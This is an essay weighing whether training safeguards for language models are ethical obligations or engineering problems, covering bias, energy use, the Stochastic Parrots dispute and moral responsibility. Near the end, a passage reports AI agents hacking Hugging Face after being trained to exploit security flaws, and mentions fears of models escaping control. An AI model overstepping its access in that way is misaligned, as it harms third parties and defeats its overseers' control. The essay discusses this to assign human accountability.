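# Whether safeguards in language model training are ethical obligations or engineering problems

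## How language models are built and where harm can enter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build the models from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web, and that text contains its writers' prejudices as well as their knowledge. Building and running the models also uses a lot of electricity. A safeguard is any step in building a model that prevents or reduces such harms, such as filtering the text or cutting energy use.

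In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began a dispute about whether safeguards are ethical obligations or engineering problems. Some people think developers owe safeguards to those their models affect, and deserve blame for leaving them out. Others see bias and energy use as technical faults that engineers can measure and reduce like any others. Some critics reject such models outright. Language models are built in several stages, and different harms enter at different stages.

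### From web pages to a working assistant

Developers begin with data curation, which means choosing the text for the corpus, the collection that the model will learn from. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published an unusually full account of this step (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The laboratory started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, pornography, junk and text in languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A corpus of this sort can still contain slurs and hostile generalisations about races, religions or sexes, which a model may later repeat. The Swiss public project Apertus used a toxicity filter to reduce this harm. It trained small programs to score web documents in nine languages for abusive content, and dropped the worst-scoring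 5 per cent in each language (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

Pre-training comes next. The corpus enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum

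L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reporting in *K2-Horizon* (2026), put its largest model through 15.1 trillion tokens in this way, followed by a shorter stretch on more carefully chosen text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and so does most of the expense. Building the base model took over 90 per cent of the computing for Olmo 3, and about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their larger model.

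The sum above measures only how well the model's predictions match the corpus. If "nurse" goes with "she" far more often than with "he" in the text, the model will give "she" the higher probability, whatever its developers think. Training on this sum can also make a model memorise whole passages and reproduce them later, including copyrighted pages or a stranger's personal details. To reduce memorisation, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the sum. The model gets no correction on those tokens, so it is less likely to learn a passage word for word. They left out about 0.3 trillion of their 15 trillion training tokens.

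After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. They may give it good answers to imitate, pairs of answers in which one is better, or tasks on which its results are scored. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained separate copies on five kinds of task, such as searching and scientific reasoning. A program scored each attempt, and training adjusted the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and finished by training it on worked examples.

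The people who write the examples and set the scores pass on preferences as well as skills, including preferences about contested moral and political subjects. Users normally cannot see these preferences. One safeguard is to write down and publish the principles a model should follow. Apertus has such a charter, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a final training stage that steers the answers of the smaller of its two new models towards it.

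The last stage is inference, when the finished model is run for users. The model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Harm at this stage may come from the user, who can use the model for fraud or for decisions it was never fit to make. The Apertus project requires people to agree to an acceptable-use policy before they can download the model. It records their agreement and can send them updates later.

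Building a language model can cause several harms even if nobody ever uses it. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and sorts harms by when they arise. Those it lists as arising before release are violations of privacy and consent in the training text, environmental damage, and the exploitation of the workers who label data. Most of the harm from bias occurs later, when the model describes someone or helps to make a decision.

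### Two kinds of bias harm

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats groups of people, to the disadvantage of some. It appears as a pattern across thousands of answers rather than in one odd answer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models for racial bias in hiring. They wrote pairs of applications that matched in education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both applicants received the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, only the applicant with the White name got a yes 953 times, and only the applicant with the Black name did 443 times.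 Overall, applicants with White names got a yes 2.12 percentage points more often.

Such an unequal decision is an allocational harm. The term comes from earlier work on automated systems, and *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses it for cases where a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. The paper distinguishes this from representational harm, where a system shows a group in a less favourable light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reproduces a well-known example from Abid and colleagues, in which a model completed "Two Muslims walked into a" with "Texas cartoon contest and opened fire." Either harm can occur without the other, since that sentence demeaned Muslims without denying anyone a job, and the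 hiring test produced unequal yes and no answers without describing anyone.

Both can happen to the same person. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for the male versions. Its written recommendations for the female versions used more adjectives that convey warmth and fewer that convey agency, such as "decisive".

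The difference in description is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had put words like "empathetic" into the women's versions and "decisive" into the men's, and the models largely repeated them. The evidence for the salary gap is stronger. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the experimenters gave both versions the same wording, and a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, though in only one of four playing a senior expert.

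Researchers classify these harms differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate category, quality of service, for models that work less well for some groups. Blodgett and colleagues count this as a representational harm. The 2026 review also calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias", a stronger claim than the evidence above supports. Blodgett and colleagues had already noted that researchers often assume this link. Of the 146 papers on bias that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

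### What the environmental cost consists of

Training a language model affects the environment through electricity use, emissions, water use and hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) counts all four for a small French model that took about three months to train on a public supercomputer.

The computers that train a model use electricity for processing, data storage, cooling and conditioning the power supply. How much warming this causes depends on how power stations generate the electricity. Researchers express it in carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e, a single unit for the warming effect of all greenhouse gases. The cooling system also evaporates water on site, and power stations use additional water elsewhere, but the headline figure for the French model leaves out the power stations' use. Mining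 the materials and making the processors, storage and cooling equipment cause emissions too. Manufacture, together with some leaked refrigerant and backup diesel, made up 46 per cent of the yearly carbon footprint of the part of the machine that trained the French model. That share would be smaller on a grid dirtier than France's, which is unusually clean, because the electricity would cause more emissions.

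The assessment stops when training ends. Every answer the model gives after that uses more power, so a full assessment would have to cover the whole time people use the model.

### Obligation and engineering

In this debate, an ethical obligation is something that developers owe to others and can be blamed for neglecting, whether or not it is profitable. An engineering problem is a task that people solve by technical means, with a stated target and a test of success.

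The two definitions are compatible, as the load limit on a bridge shows. Engineers calculate the limit from the span and the strength of the steel, and they can check it by parking loaded lorries on the deck. The builder also owes a sound bridge to everyone who drives across. If it falls under a lawful load, people will blame the builder, and the higher cost of stronger girders will not excuse the failure. Even a builder who fully accepts this duty still has to calculate how strong the girders must be.

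Some safeguards for language models have an ethical purpose and are carried out through engineering. Website owners can post a file, named robots.txt, that tells automated crawlers to keep out. Many owners added AI companies' crawlers to the file only after web archives had already copied their pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the January 2025 version of the file for the sites that contributed the most text. If a site had opted out, they removed its pages from their data, including those archived as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of their English text. Their stated reasons include respect for the owners' consent and the risk of breaking the law.

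Many tasks fit only one of the definitions. During pre-training of the largest K2-Horizon model, the prediction error sometimes rose suddenly, and the team resumed from an earlier saved copy 40 times. That was an engineering problem, and the team didn't owe a solution to anyone outside the project. By contrast, developers may well owe a decent wage to the workers who label training data, but they don't need to invent anything to pay it.

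### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about safeguards comes from people answering different questions. One is whether anything is owed, and to whom. A paying customer has a contract, but many people whom a model affects do not, including the job applicant it marks down, the website owner, a Muslim reader who comes across the sentence about the cartoon contest, and someone who lives with the effects of the emissions and has never used a chatbot. Courts have begun to consider the applicant's position. Gao and colleagues note that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, although Workday's customers are the employers. A ruling on legal liability does not settle whether there is a moral obligation.

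Even if developers owe applicants equal treatment, it is unclear whether a technique can deliver it. Gao and colleagues ran their test on thirteen models released in 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The researchers consider a bias in either direction unfair. They suspect that changes in post-training explain the difference from earlier models, which would mean that training techniques can reduce a bias but can also reverse it. They did not test that explanation, and their evidence about the earlier period comes from a single model.

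Not everyone would define the fault as they do, which raises a further question: *who sets the target?* Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, tie social bias to "historical and structural power asymmetries", and on that definition it is less obvious that a tilt towards Black applicants counts. They also give a formula for fairness between groups:

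|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

M is a measured outcome, G and G′ are two groups, and ε is the largest acceptable gap between them in M. If M is the rate of interview offers, GPT-3.5-turbo passes when ε is three percentage points and fails when it is one. The formula does not specify which M or ε to use, and Gallegos and colleagues call the choice of M "subjective and contextual".

The choice of M can decide the verdict. In the interview test, the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. Keita and colleagues asked five models for salaries, and all five gave the male versions more, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. These findings do not contradict each other, because the tests covered different decisions, but a developer who aimed only at equal interview rates could meet that target and still leave women with lower salary estimates. Environmental targets depend on similar choices. If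 Léobet and colleagues had counted only electricity, they would have reported little more than half the yearly footprint that they did. Developers usually make these choices themselves, though the employers who buy the systems, the people affected by them and the legislature could each claim a say.

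## The dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

Language models were growing quickly when *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared in 2021. BERT, an influential early model from Google, has 340 million parameters. Switch-C, which Google described in 2021, has 1.57 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many. In the paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a co-author. The group wanted researchers to work out what a larger model was for, and who would bear its burdens, before building it, but proposed no maximum size.

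### Energy, web text and accountability

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that, at the scale language models had reached, "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". It relied on an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 284-tonne figure included an automated search through many possible designs, and other researchers have since disputed it. Strubell's team also estimated that raising a standard score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing.

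Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models. Rising seas will probably cover the Maldives by 2100, and floods in Sudan had recently affected 800,000 people, yet nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. This moral argument does not depend on the exact amount of carbon emitted. But one training run adds very little to climate change, so the argument applies more strongly to the direction of the whole industry than to a single model.

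"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" next argued that each step of collecting text from the web leaves people out, even though the web is so large that it seems to include everyone. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links that Reddit users had posted, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some people off such sites. Crawlers find pages through links, so they are likely to miss little-known blogs, such as those where older people write about age discrimination. Filters then remove more text. One large web corpus excluded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but also pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

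Adding more text of the same kind does not correct the imbalance, and it makes the corpus harder to inspect. Bender and colleagues used the term *documentation debt* for a corpus that nobody documented while it was being built and that has become too large to document afterwards. They argued that without documentation, nobody can study the text to reduce the harm, and the people harmed have no recourse.

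Bender and colleagues also doubted that developers could find every problem by testing the finished model. Some automated tools for scoring abusive language give a sentence a worse score merely because it mentions a marginalised group. Testers also have to know beforehand which groups to check, and most studies had started from American categories. Even a perfect tool would need a definition of the problem it was meant to detect. Men and women differ in what they judge to be sexual harassment online, so any definition that a developer writes into a program will match some people's judgments and not others'. Bender and colleagues called such work "necessarily political", and on their view the question of who chooses the definition is part of the ethical question.

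The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a language model that combines words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into its output anyway, because they are used to fluent language coming from somebody who means it. In one case from the paper, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with imaginary sympathisers, which would make a recruit feel part of a crowd.

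"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traced these risks to text that can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". That lack of accountability was a result of how companies were behaving, and they could behave differently. For example, a company chose to run the translation software and could have accepted responsibility for the result.

### Planning before building

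"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh the financial and environmental costs before deciding what to build. They should set aside money for documentation and collect only as much text as that budget can cover. They should also consult the people the system would affect, including those who would never use it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also recommends the pre-mortem, a business exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. A team planning a recruitment assistant might imagine a court finding that the assistant had marked down older applicants. The team could trace this to old hiring records in the training data, then choose other data, limit what the assistant does, or drop the project.

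Bender and colleagues also recommended techniques. They wanted researchers to report energy use and run experiments where the electricity is cleaner, and they asked whether developers could put a hidden watermark in synthetic text so that others could detect it. These techniques make a planned model less harmful, but a pre-mortem can change the plan itself because it happens before people commit to an idea. Once committed, they are less likely to give the idea up when they see evidence of harm.

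This proposal goes beyond treating safeguards as engineering problems, since outsiders would help choose the engineers' goals as well as benefit when they are met. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks the field to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", not to stop the research. It does not specify how much harm would outweigh how much benefit, or who decides when the people consulted disagree. A company could hold a pre-mortem and write down the risks without changing its plans.

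### Google's objection and Gebru's departure

In late 2020, before the paper was published, Google managers asked the Google employees among the authors to withdraw it or remove their names. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that it ignored too much relevant work. He said it left out later research showing much greater energy efficiency, as well as recent methods for reducing bias. Dean also complained that the authors had allowed one day for an internal review that normally took two weeks.

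The published version answers the complaint about energy better than the one about bias. It covers compressed versions of BERT, proposals to judge research by its efficiency, and tools for measuring energy use, but argues that even the compressed models depend on large amounts of data and processing. On bias, it has several pages about how prejudice enters a model and why it is hard to measure, but very little about correcting a trained model. It suggests that further training on carefully chosen text might help. The computer scientist Goldberg, who had read an earlier draft, wrote in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that the final version was much improved, so Dean may have been objecting to a weaker text.

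In his complaint, Dean treats both harms as engineering problems on which colleagues were making progress. Such progress also matters to the ethical argument, because people in the Maldives have much weaker grounds for complaint if a model takes a hundredth of the energy to train. But greater efficiency does not settle who should weigh the remaining harm, and a developer can use the saved energy to train a bigger model.

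On 2 December 2020 Gebru tweeted that she had been fired, as Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) recounts. Google said she had resigned. She had written to managers with conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and had said that otherwise she would work towards a leaving date. Dean said that Google accepted her decision. Gebru denied resigning. She said she had expected to discuss a date after her holiday, but Google ended her employment at once, citing a critical email she had sent to colleagues. Both sides agree that she set conditions but disagree about whether that amounted to resigning.

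Mitchell signed the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three more people who are not named on the paper. The dispute made the paper famous, and Tech Brew reports that searches for "large language models" rose sharply the following week. The dispute is not evidence for or against the paper's claims, but it exposes a weakness in the remedies, because asking researchers to raise risks early is of limited use if their employer can decide whether anyone outside hears about them.

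### Is size the problem?

Goldberg agreed with most of the paper but thought it was wrong to criticize the size of models, because none of its concerns was actually about size. The environmental concern is about computing, which does not always rise with the number of parameters. Switch-C has an enormous number of parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. Other models reuse the same parameters many times, so they need a lot of energy despite their small size. Similarly, a small model trained on bad text can be as racist as a large one. Goldberg feared that the public would conclude that small models were safe and that governments should regulate size.

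Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data. The paper's opening lines support her, since they measure size by both parameters and data. Goldberg answered that even on this reading, the paper shows only that a large corpus is not automatically diverse or good, and gives no reason to think that a large corpus of good text would be worse than a small one.

Some of the paper's concerns, however, do depend on size. The paper cites research by Carlini and colleagues in which personal details from the training text were easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones. Documentation debt depends on size by definition. A commenter on Goldberg's page, who accepted the point about energy, added that large models need more equipment to run, which discourages researchers from studying how they work and what biases they have.

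Documentation has since turned out to be more feasible than the paper implies, at least in one sense. Anyone can examine the sources and filters that the Allen Institute published for Olmo 3, but nobody has read all the text. Reading the 9.7 billion documents that passed the filters would take about 300 years at one document a second, nonstop. Whether such a corpus is small enough to document therefore depends on what the documentation has to include. Bender and colleagues wanted it to cover the developers' motives and the people whom errors might hurt, which a developer can describe for a corpus of any size.

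Small datasets also have risks. Another commenter, Roman Werpachowski, pointed to a German credit dataset of 1,000 entries that researchers often use to test fairness. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would include fewer than one on average. Researchers can deliberately include more people from small groups, the kind of careful selection Bender and colleagues recommend. But Werpachowski warned that whoever selects the data also brings biases, and that social scientists have often misjudged the communities they studied.

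Goldberg is largely right about bias, because using a smaller model does not avoid it. His objection is weaker on privacy and documentation, and it hardly affects the proposals for planning, since a team can hold a pre-mortem for a model of any size.

### Advocacy and benefits

The critic Michael Lissack made a more hostile attack in January 2021, calling the paper advocacy presented as research. Lissack argued that it was not identified as a position paper, did not set out its assumptions, and recited possible harms as though benefits did not matter. Goldberg similarly complained that the paper assumed without argument that a model should not simply reflect language as people use it.

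Much of the paper is advocacy. It brings together other people's findings, runs no experiment of its own, and recommends a course of action. It hardly conceals this, since the abstract announces recommendations. One commenter on Goldberg's page replied that most research on language models rests on an unstated assumption that bigger is better, and that nobody calls those papers one-sided. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't show that Bender and colleagues stated their own assumptions. Another commenter noted that the paper describes many of the harms as ones that can follow if a model produces abusive text and people read it. Read that way, the passage is a warning and doesn't prescribe how every model should behave.

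The charge about benefits is overstated. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that larger models did better on many tasks, and considered whether holding back would hurt people who benefit from them, such as deaf people who use automatic captions. They answered that there might be other ways to improve captions, and that if large models proved essential, developers could keep them for that use while limiting the harm from synthetic text. But they examined only that one benefit, and left it to the researchers they were addressing to weigh the benefits as a whole against the drawbacks.

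Lissack also disagrees with Bender and colleagues about how to weigh gains against losses. If only the total matters, large gains for users can make up for smaller losses elsewhere. Bender and colleagues objected that the gains and losses "do not accrue to the same people". An assistant that helps users in London does nothing for a family displaced by floods in Sudan. If developers owe that family something, benefits to other people do not meet that obligation, though they may affect how much the family can reasonably demand.

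### What has held up by 2026

The claim about meaning has held up least well. It came from an earlier paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions (E) and what speakers intend to communicate with them (I). These intentions are about something outside language. They concluded that a model trained only on text cannot learn M, because it receives E without I.

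Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, accepts the 2021 paper's ethical concerns but rejects this argument. Gyges objects that the conclusion follows from the definition, so no observation could count against it, and that leading models no longer train on text alone. Developers also train them on images and, in post-training, reward them when their code passes tests. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a collection of programs with tests could supply part of the missing connection to meaning.

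Gyges also cites a 2024 finding by Huh and colleagues that networks trained on text alone develop internal representations similar to those of networks trained on images, and that the similarity increases as the models grow. This is hard to reconcile with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which describes a system "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language. The paper also suggested that models might be cheating their way through tests of understanding. That may have been true of some tests in 2021, but it cannot explain how models write working software and solve problems in research mathematics.

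Some sympathetic readers have narrower doubts. Salvaggio (2026) defends the metaphor, taking it to describe fluent text that has no informed intention behind it and nobody answerable for it. But Salvaggio struggles with the paper's claim that such text does not use any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now use people's ratings to fit models' answers to an imagined reader.

Mitchell and Bender each published a restatement in 2026. Mitchell denied that AI as a whole is a stochastic parrot and applied the phrase to language models rather than to the larger systems that companies build around them. This narrower claim is easier to defend but covers less of what people use. Bender has conceded less. In a public exchange reproduced in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, she challenged Salvaggio for seeming to suggest that models can do something that "On the Dangers of Stochastic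 Parrots" denied in 2021. The paper did state that "no actual language understanding is taking place", but performing a task well does not settle whether a model understands.

Bender and colleagues predicted that models would reproduce and even amplify the prejudices in their training text, but the evidence is mixed. In a hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo showed the predicted bias, while most of the newer models were biased in the opposite direction. The training text alone no longer predicts which group a finished model will favour, so the paper's thin treatment of how models are corrected after initial training is a bigger gap now than it was in 2021.

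The paper's concern about the energy needed to run models looks stronger. Bender and colleagues noted that using a model might eventually take far more energy than training it, which matters more now that people use chatbots every day. Bender and Gebru have continued to raise such concerns. Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to speak out about environmental damage and exploitative labour in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. In a podcast interview that Duran (2026) introduced in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru described the toll of data centres and argued that they are not really necessary.

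The point about accountability has lasted best. It applies more strongly to AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. In October 2026 the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported Gebru's warning that companies must not use a model's "loss of control" to escape responsibility. The warning applies even if a model is more than a stochastic parrot, because a capable agent can do more damage and someone still chose to release it.

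Salvaggio and Gyges disagree about the metaphor, but both think the ethical case does not depend on the claim that models are useless. Gyges observes that governments can use language models for mass surveillance because the models work. Most of the 2021 remedies still apply, since a team can document its corpus and consult the people affected whether or not its model understands anything. Bender has moved towards a harder position in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), where she and Muldowney call support for "responsible" use an untenable middle ground.

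## The case that safeguards are owed to other people

In 2021 Bender recommended safeguards, and by 2026 she was rejecting "responsible" use altogether. Both positions assume that developers owe something to people who are not their customers. Arguments from harm, fairness, consent and professional duty support that assumption. They justify protecting different people, and someone can reject one and still accept the others.

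### Foreseeable harm

The most direct argument runs as follows.

- Premise 1: People should not cause harm that they can foresee and could avoid at a reasonable cost.
- Premise 2: A language model without safeguards harms some people, such as job applicants whom it marks down because of their names.
- Premise 3: Its developers can foresee this harm and could reduce it at a reasonable cost.
- Conclusion: Developers owe those people safeguards.

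Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The other two concern facts, and philosophers have a standard way to test them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold a person responsible for an outcome only if their actions helped to cause it, they could have known what might follow, and they were free to act differently.

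The condition about knowledge is the easiest to meet. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet as an experiment. It spread much faster than he expected. One scholar, Friedman, asked whether he had been negligent, since worms were new and nobody had much experience of them. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Developers of language models have likewise had years of published warnings about biased output. They may not know which group a model will favor, since older and newer models showed opposite biases in hiring tests. But they can still know that an untested model might treat groups differently, and that is enough to create a duty to test.

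Causation is harder to establish because so many people contribute to a model. The reasonableness of the cost also varies by safeguard, since testing a model is cheaper than retraining a large one. Each safeguard therefore needs its own justification.

### Costs to people who gain little

- Premise 1: It is unfair to benefit from an activity while leaving much of the cost to people who gain little from it.
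- Premise 2: Those who build and use language models benefit in this way.
- Conclusion: They owe it to the people who bear the cost to reduce it or make up for it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" applied this reasoning to climate change. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026), the software developer Tim Bray extends it to work, arguing that companies aim to replace hundreds of millions of knowledge workers with software agents. He adds that the models depend on badly paid people, mostly in poorer countries, who do distressing work to correct the models' faults.

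A common reply is that the critics eat meat and fly on planes, which also harm other people. Bender and Muldowney dismiss this as an accusation of hypocrisy and "a recipe for inaction, on any front". They are right that one unfair practice does not excuse another. Still, almost every industry does some harm to outsiders, and few people think every industry should close. The first premise needs a limit, which would depend on how large the harm is and how easily the industry could avoid it. The second premise could also become less true over time, because a family in Sudan that gets useful medical advice from a chatbot benefits from the technology.

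The conclusion allows for compensation as well as safeguards. For a translator who has lost work to a model, money may be a better remedy than any change to the model.

Those who benefit don't all owe the same amount. *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research*, a study of health researchers in Britain, reviews arguments from environmental ethics that parties are more responsible if they have contributed more to the damage or have more resources to change things. A large AI company owes more on both grounds than a university laboratory or a person who uses a chatbot at home.

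### Text taken without consent

- Premise 1: Using other people's work for profit requires their consent, at least if the use threatens their income.
- Premise 2: Developers train models on the work of writers who never consented, and the models then compete with those writers.
- Conclusion: Developers owe the writers a choice, a payment or both.

Bray calls training models on other people's writing "systematic theft". One objection is that people also learn from each other's writing, and a novelist does not need permission from every author she has read. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether training a model is like reading. The clearest difference is scale, because no reader takes in billions of pages and then writes for millions of customers at once. A model might therefore threaten an author's income, which a single reader seldom does.

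Bray thinks this wrong might be put right. Radio stations pay royalties on songs through collecting societies such as ASCAP and BMI, and Bray suggests that a model could list the sources behind each answer so that their authors would receive royalties too. He points out that Google's search engine already lists sources, but that task is easier because a search tool can record which pages it looked up. Pre-training spreads the influence of each text across billions of parameters and leaves no simple record of which texts shaped a sentence. Bray accepts that assigning credit may be impossible, and concludes that ethical uses of AI would then be impossible too. This goes too far, since developers could pay a flat fee for every text in the corpus without tracing anything.

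The argument from consent also covers fewer people than the argument from harm. A blogger can consent to the use of a post, but not on behalf of the neighbour whose illness it describes. The argument doesn't cover job applicants either, because a model could learn the same prejudices from writers who had all consented.

### Professional duty

- Premise 1: People who take on a professional role owe the care that the role demands, beyond what they owe as private individuals.
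- Premise 2: Building models that affect people's health, income or reputation is such a role.
- Premise 3: The care it demands includes testing for known harms and recording what the tests find.
- Conclusion: The people who build models owe these safeguards even if nobody else would.

In the college course notes *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, Pecorino defines negligence as a failure to meet the standard of one's profession or position that results in harm. The notes summarize the philosopher Deborah Johnson's discussion of the year 2000 problem, when people feared that computers would fail because many programs could not handle the new date. Computing professionals knew about the fault and were slow to act, but they eventually did. The disaster did not happen, and Johnson judged that they had done what their role required.

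Standards for training language models are still weak. A medical board can strike off a surgeon who ignores accepted practice, but nobody needs a licence to train a model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes emerging standards, including audits and formal ways to document data, but adds that they do not guarantee accountability on their own. An engineer's manager may also not want an audit, and employees who insist may end up leaving, as Gebru left Google.

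### When many people contribute to a harm

Cooper and colleagues, who include Helen Nissenbaum, revisit an account she published in 1996. Nissenbaum took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. She then described four barriers to blame that computers create. One is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who clearly both caused it and was at fault.

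Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. In a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a program. Several teams write its parts, often reusing code from elsewhere. The finished program relies on other programs, which may be faulty, and the machine it runs on may be faulty too.

A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing and exaggerated claims about reliability. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any one person. Nissenbaum thought several people should have answered for the overdoses, though not equally, and warned against treating such a harm as an accident just because blame is hard to trace.

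A biased hiring assistant has at least as many contributors. One organisation archives the web pages, a laboratory filters them and trains a model, and contractors rate its answers. A software firm then adapts the model, and an employer decides how to use the scores. Cooper and colleagues note that the original developer may be partly to blame if it never made clear what the model was fit for. They see tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge. For instance, developers could run the same hiring test before and after each stage to find where a gap appears.

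Tracing does not help if no single contribution makes a difference. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation, gives the example of a man trapped by a fallen beam in an earthquake. Three people pass by separately, hear him and walk on, and he dies. Lifting the beam would have taken two of them, so no one person's indifference explains his death, yet it seems right to feel indignant at all three over it.

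Carbon emissions raise the same difficulty, but with far more contributors. *Taxing Meat*, a paper on antibiotic resistance, argues that each member of a responsible group owes a fair share toward preventing the harm or making up for it, even if that share has no perceptible effect. This gives a developer a reason to cut energy use regardless of how much one model warms the planet. But people can still disagree about what a fair share is, and a share based on revenue could differ a lot from one based on emissions.

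*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests that responsibility for a bias in the English language may extend to the whole community of English speakers, past and present. That may be so, but it was developers and employers, not English speakers as a whole, who decided to sort job applications with the patterns in the language, and they can still change the result.

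One practical response is to decide in advance who will answer for a harm. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can question the actor and may impose a penalty. The actor can be a company officer who did not cause the harm, and the forum can include the people who suffered it. An applicant would then not need to find out which engineer made the mistake.

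### Blaming the model

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is the habit of blaming the computer. She compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. Gebru made a related charge in the October 2026 interview on Eastmoney, when asked about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. She said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then failed to isolate the test from the internet. In her view, the story of a super-powerful AI that broke loose distracts people from the company's poor security.

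The interviewer also raised American press reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. An officer discovered the error just before a planned interception. Gebru would hold the supplier responsible if it had marketed the system misleadingly or for an unsuitable use, and would also hold the users responsible if they prepared to act on unchecked intelligence.

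The philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap" is a more careful version of the excuse that Gebru attacks. As people lose control over complex systems, he argued, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible. But a company that cannot predict what an agent will do still decides where to test it and whether to release it. If the company has publicly warned that its models might escape control, it also cannot claim that it did not know. Gebru thinks such warnings are largely marketing, but if they are sincere and correct, they give the company more reason to take care.

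Some familiar phrases also make it unclear who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues object to "accountable algorithms" because only an algorithm's owners, not the algorithm itself, can bear moral responsibility. Walther (2026), in *Why ‘AI Ethics’ Is a Misnomer*, warns that the language around "AI ethics" can misplace accountability.

### Three strengths of obligation

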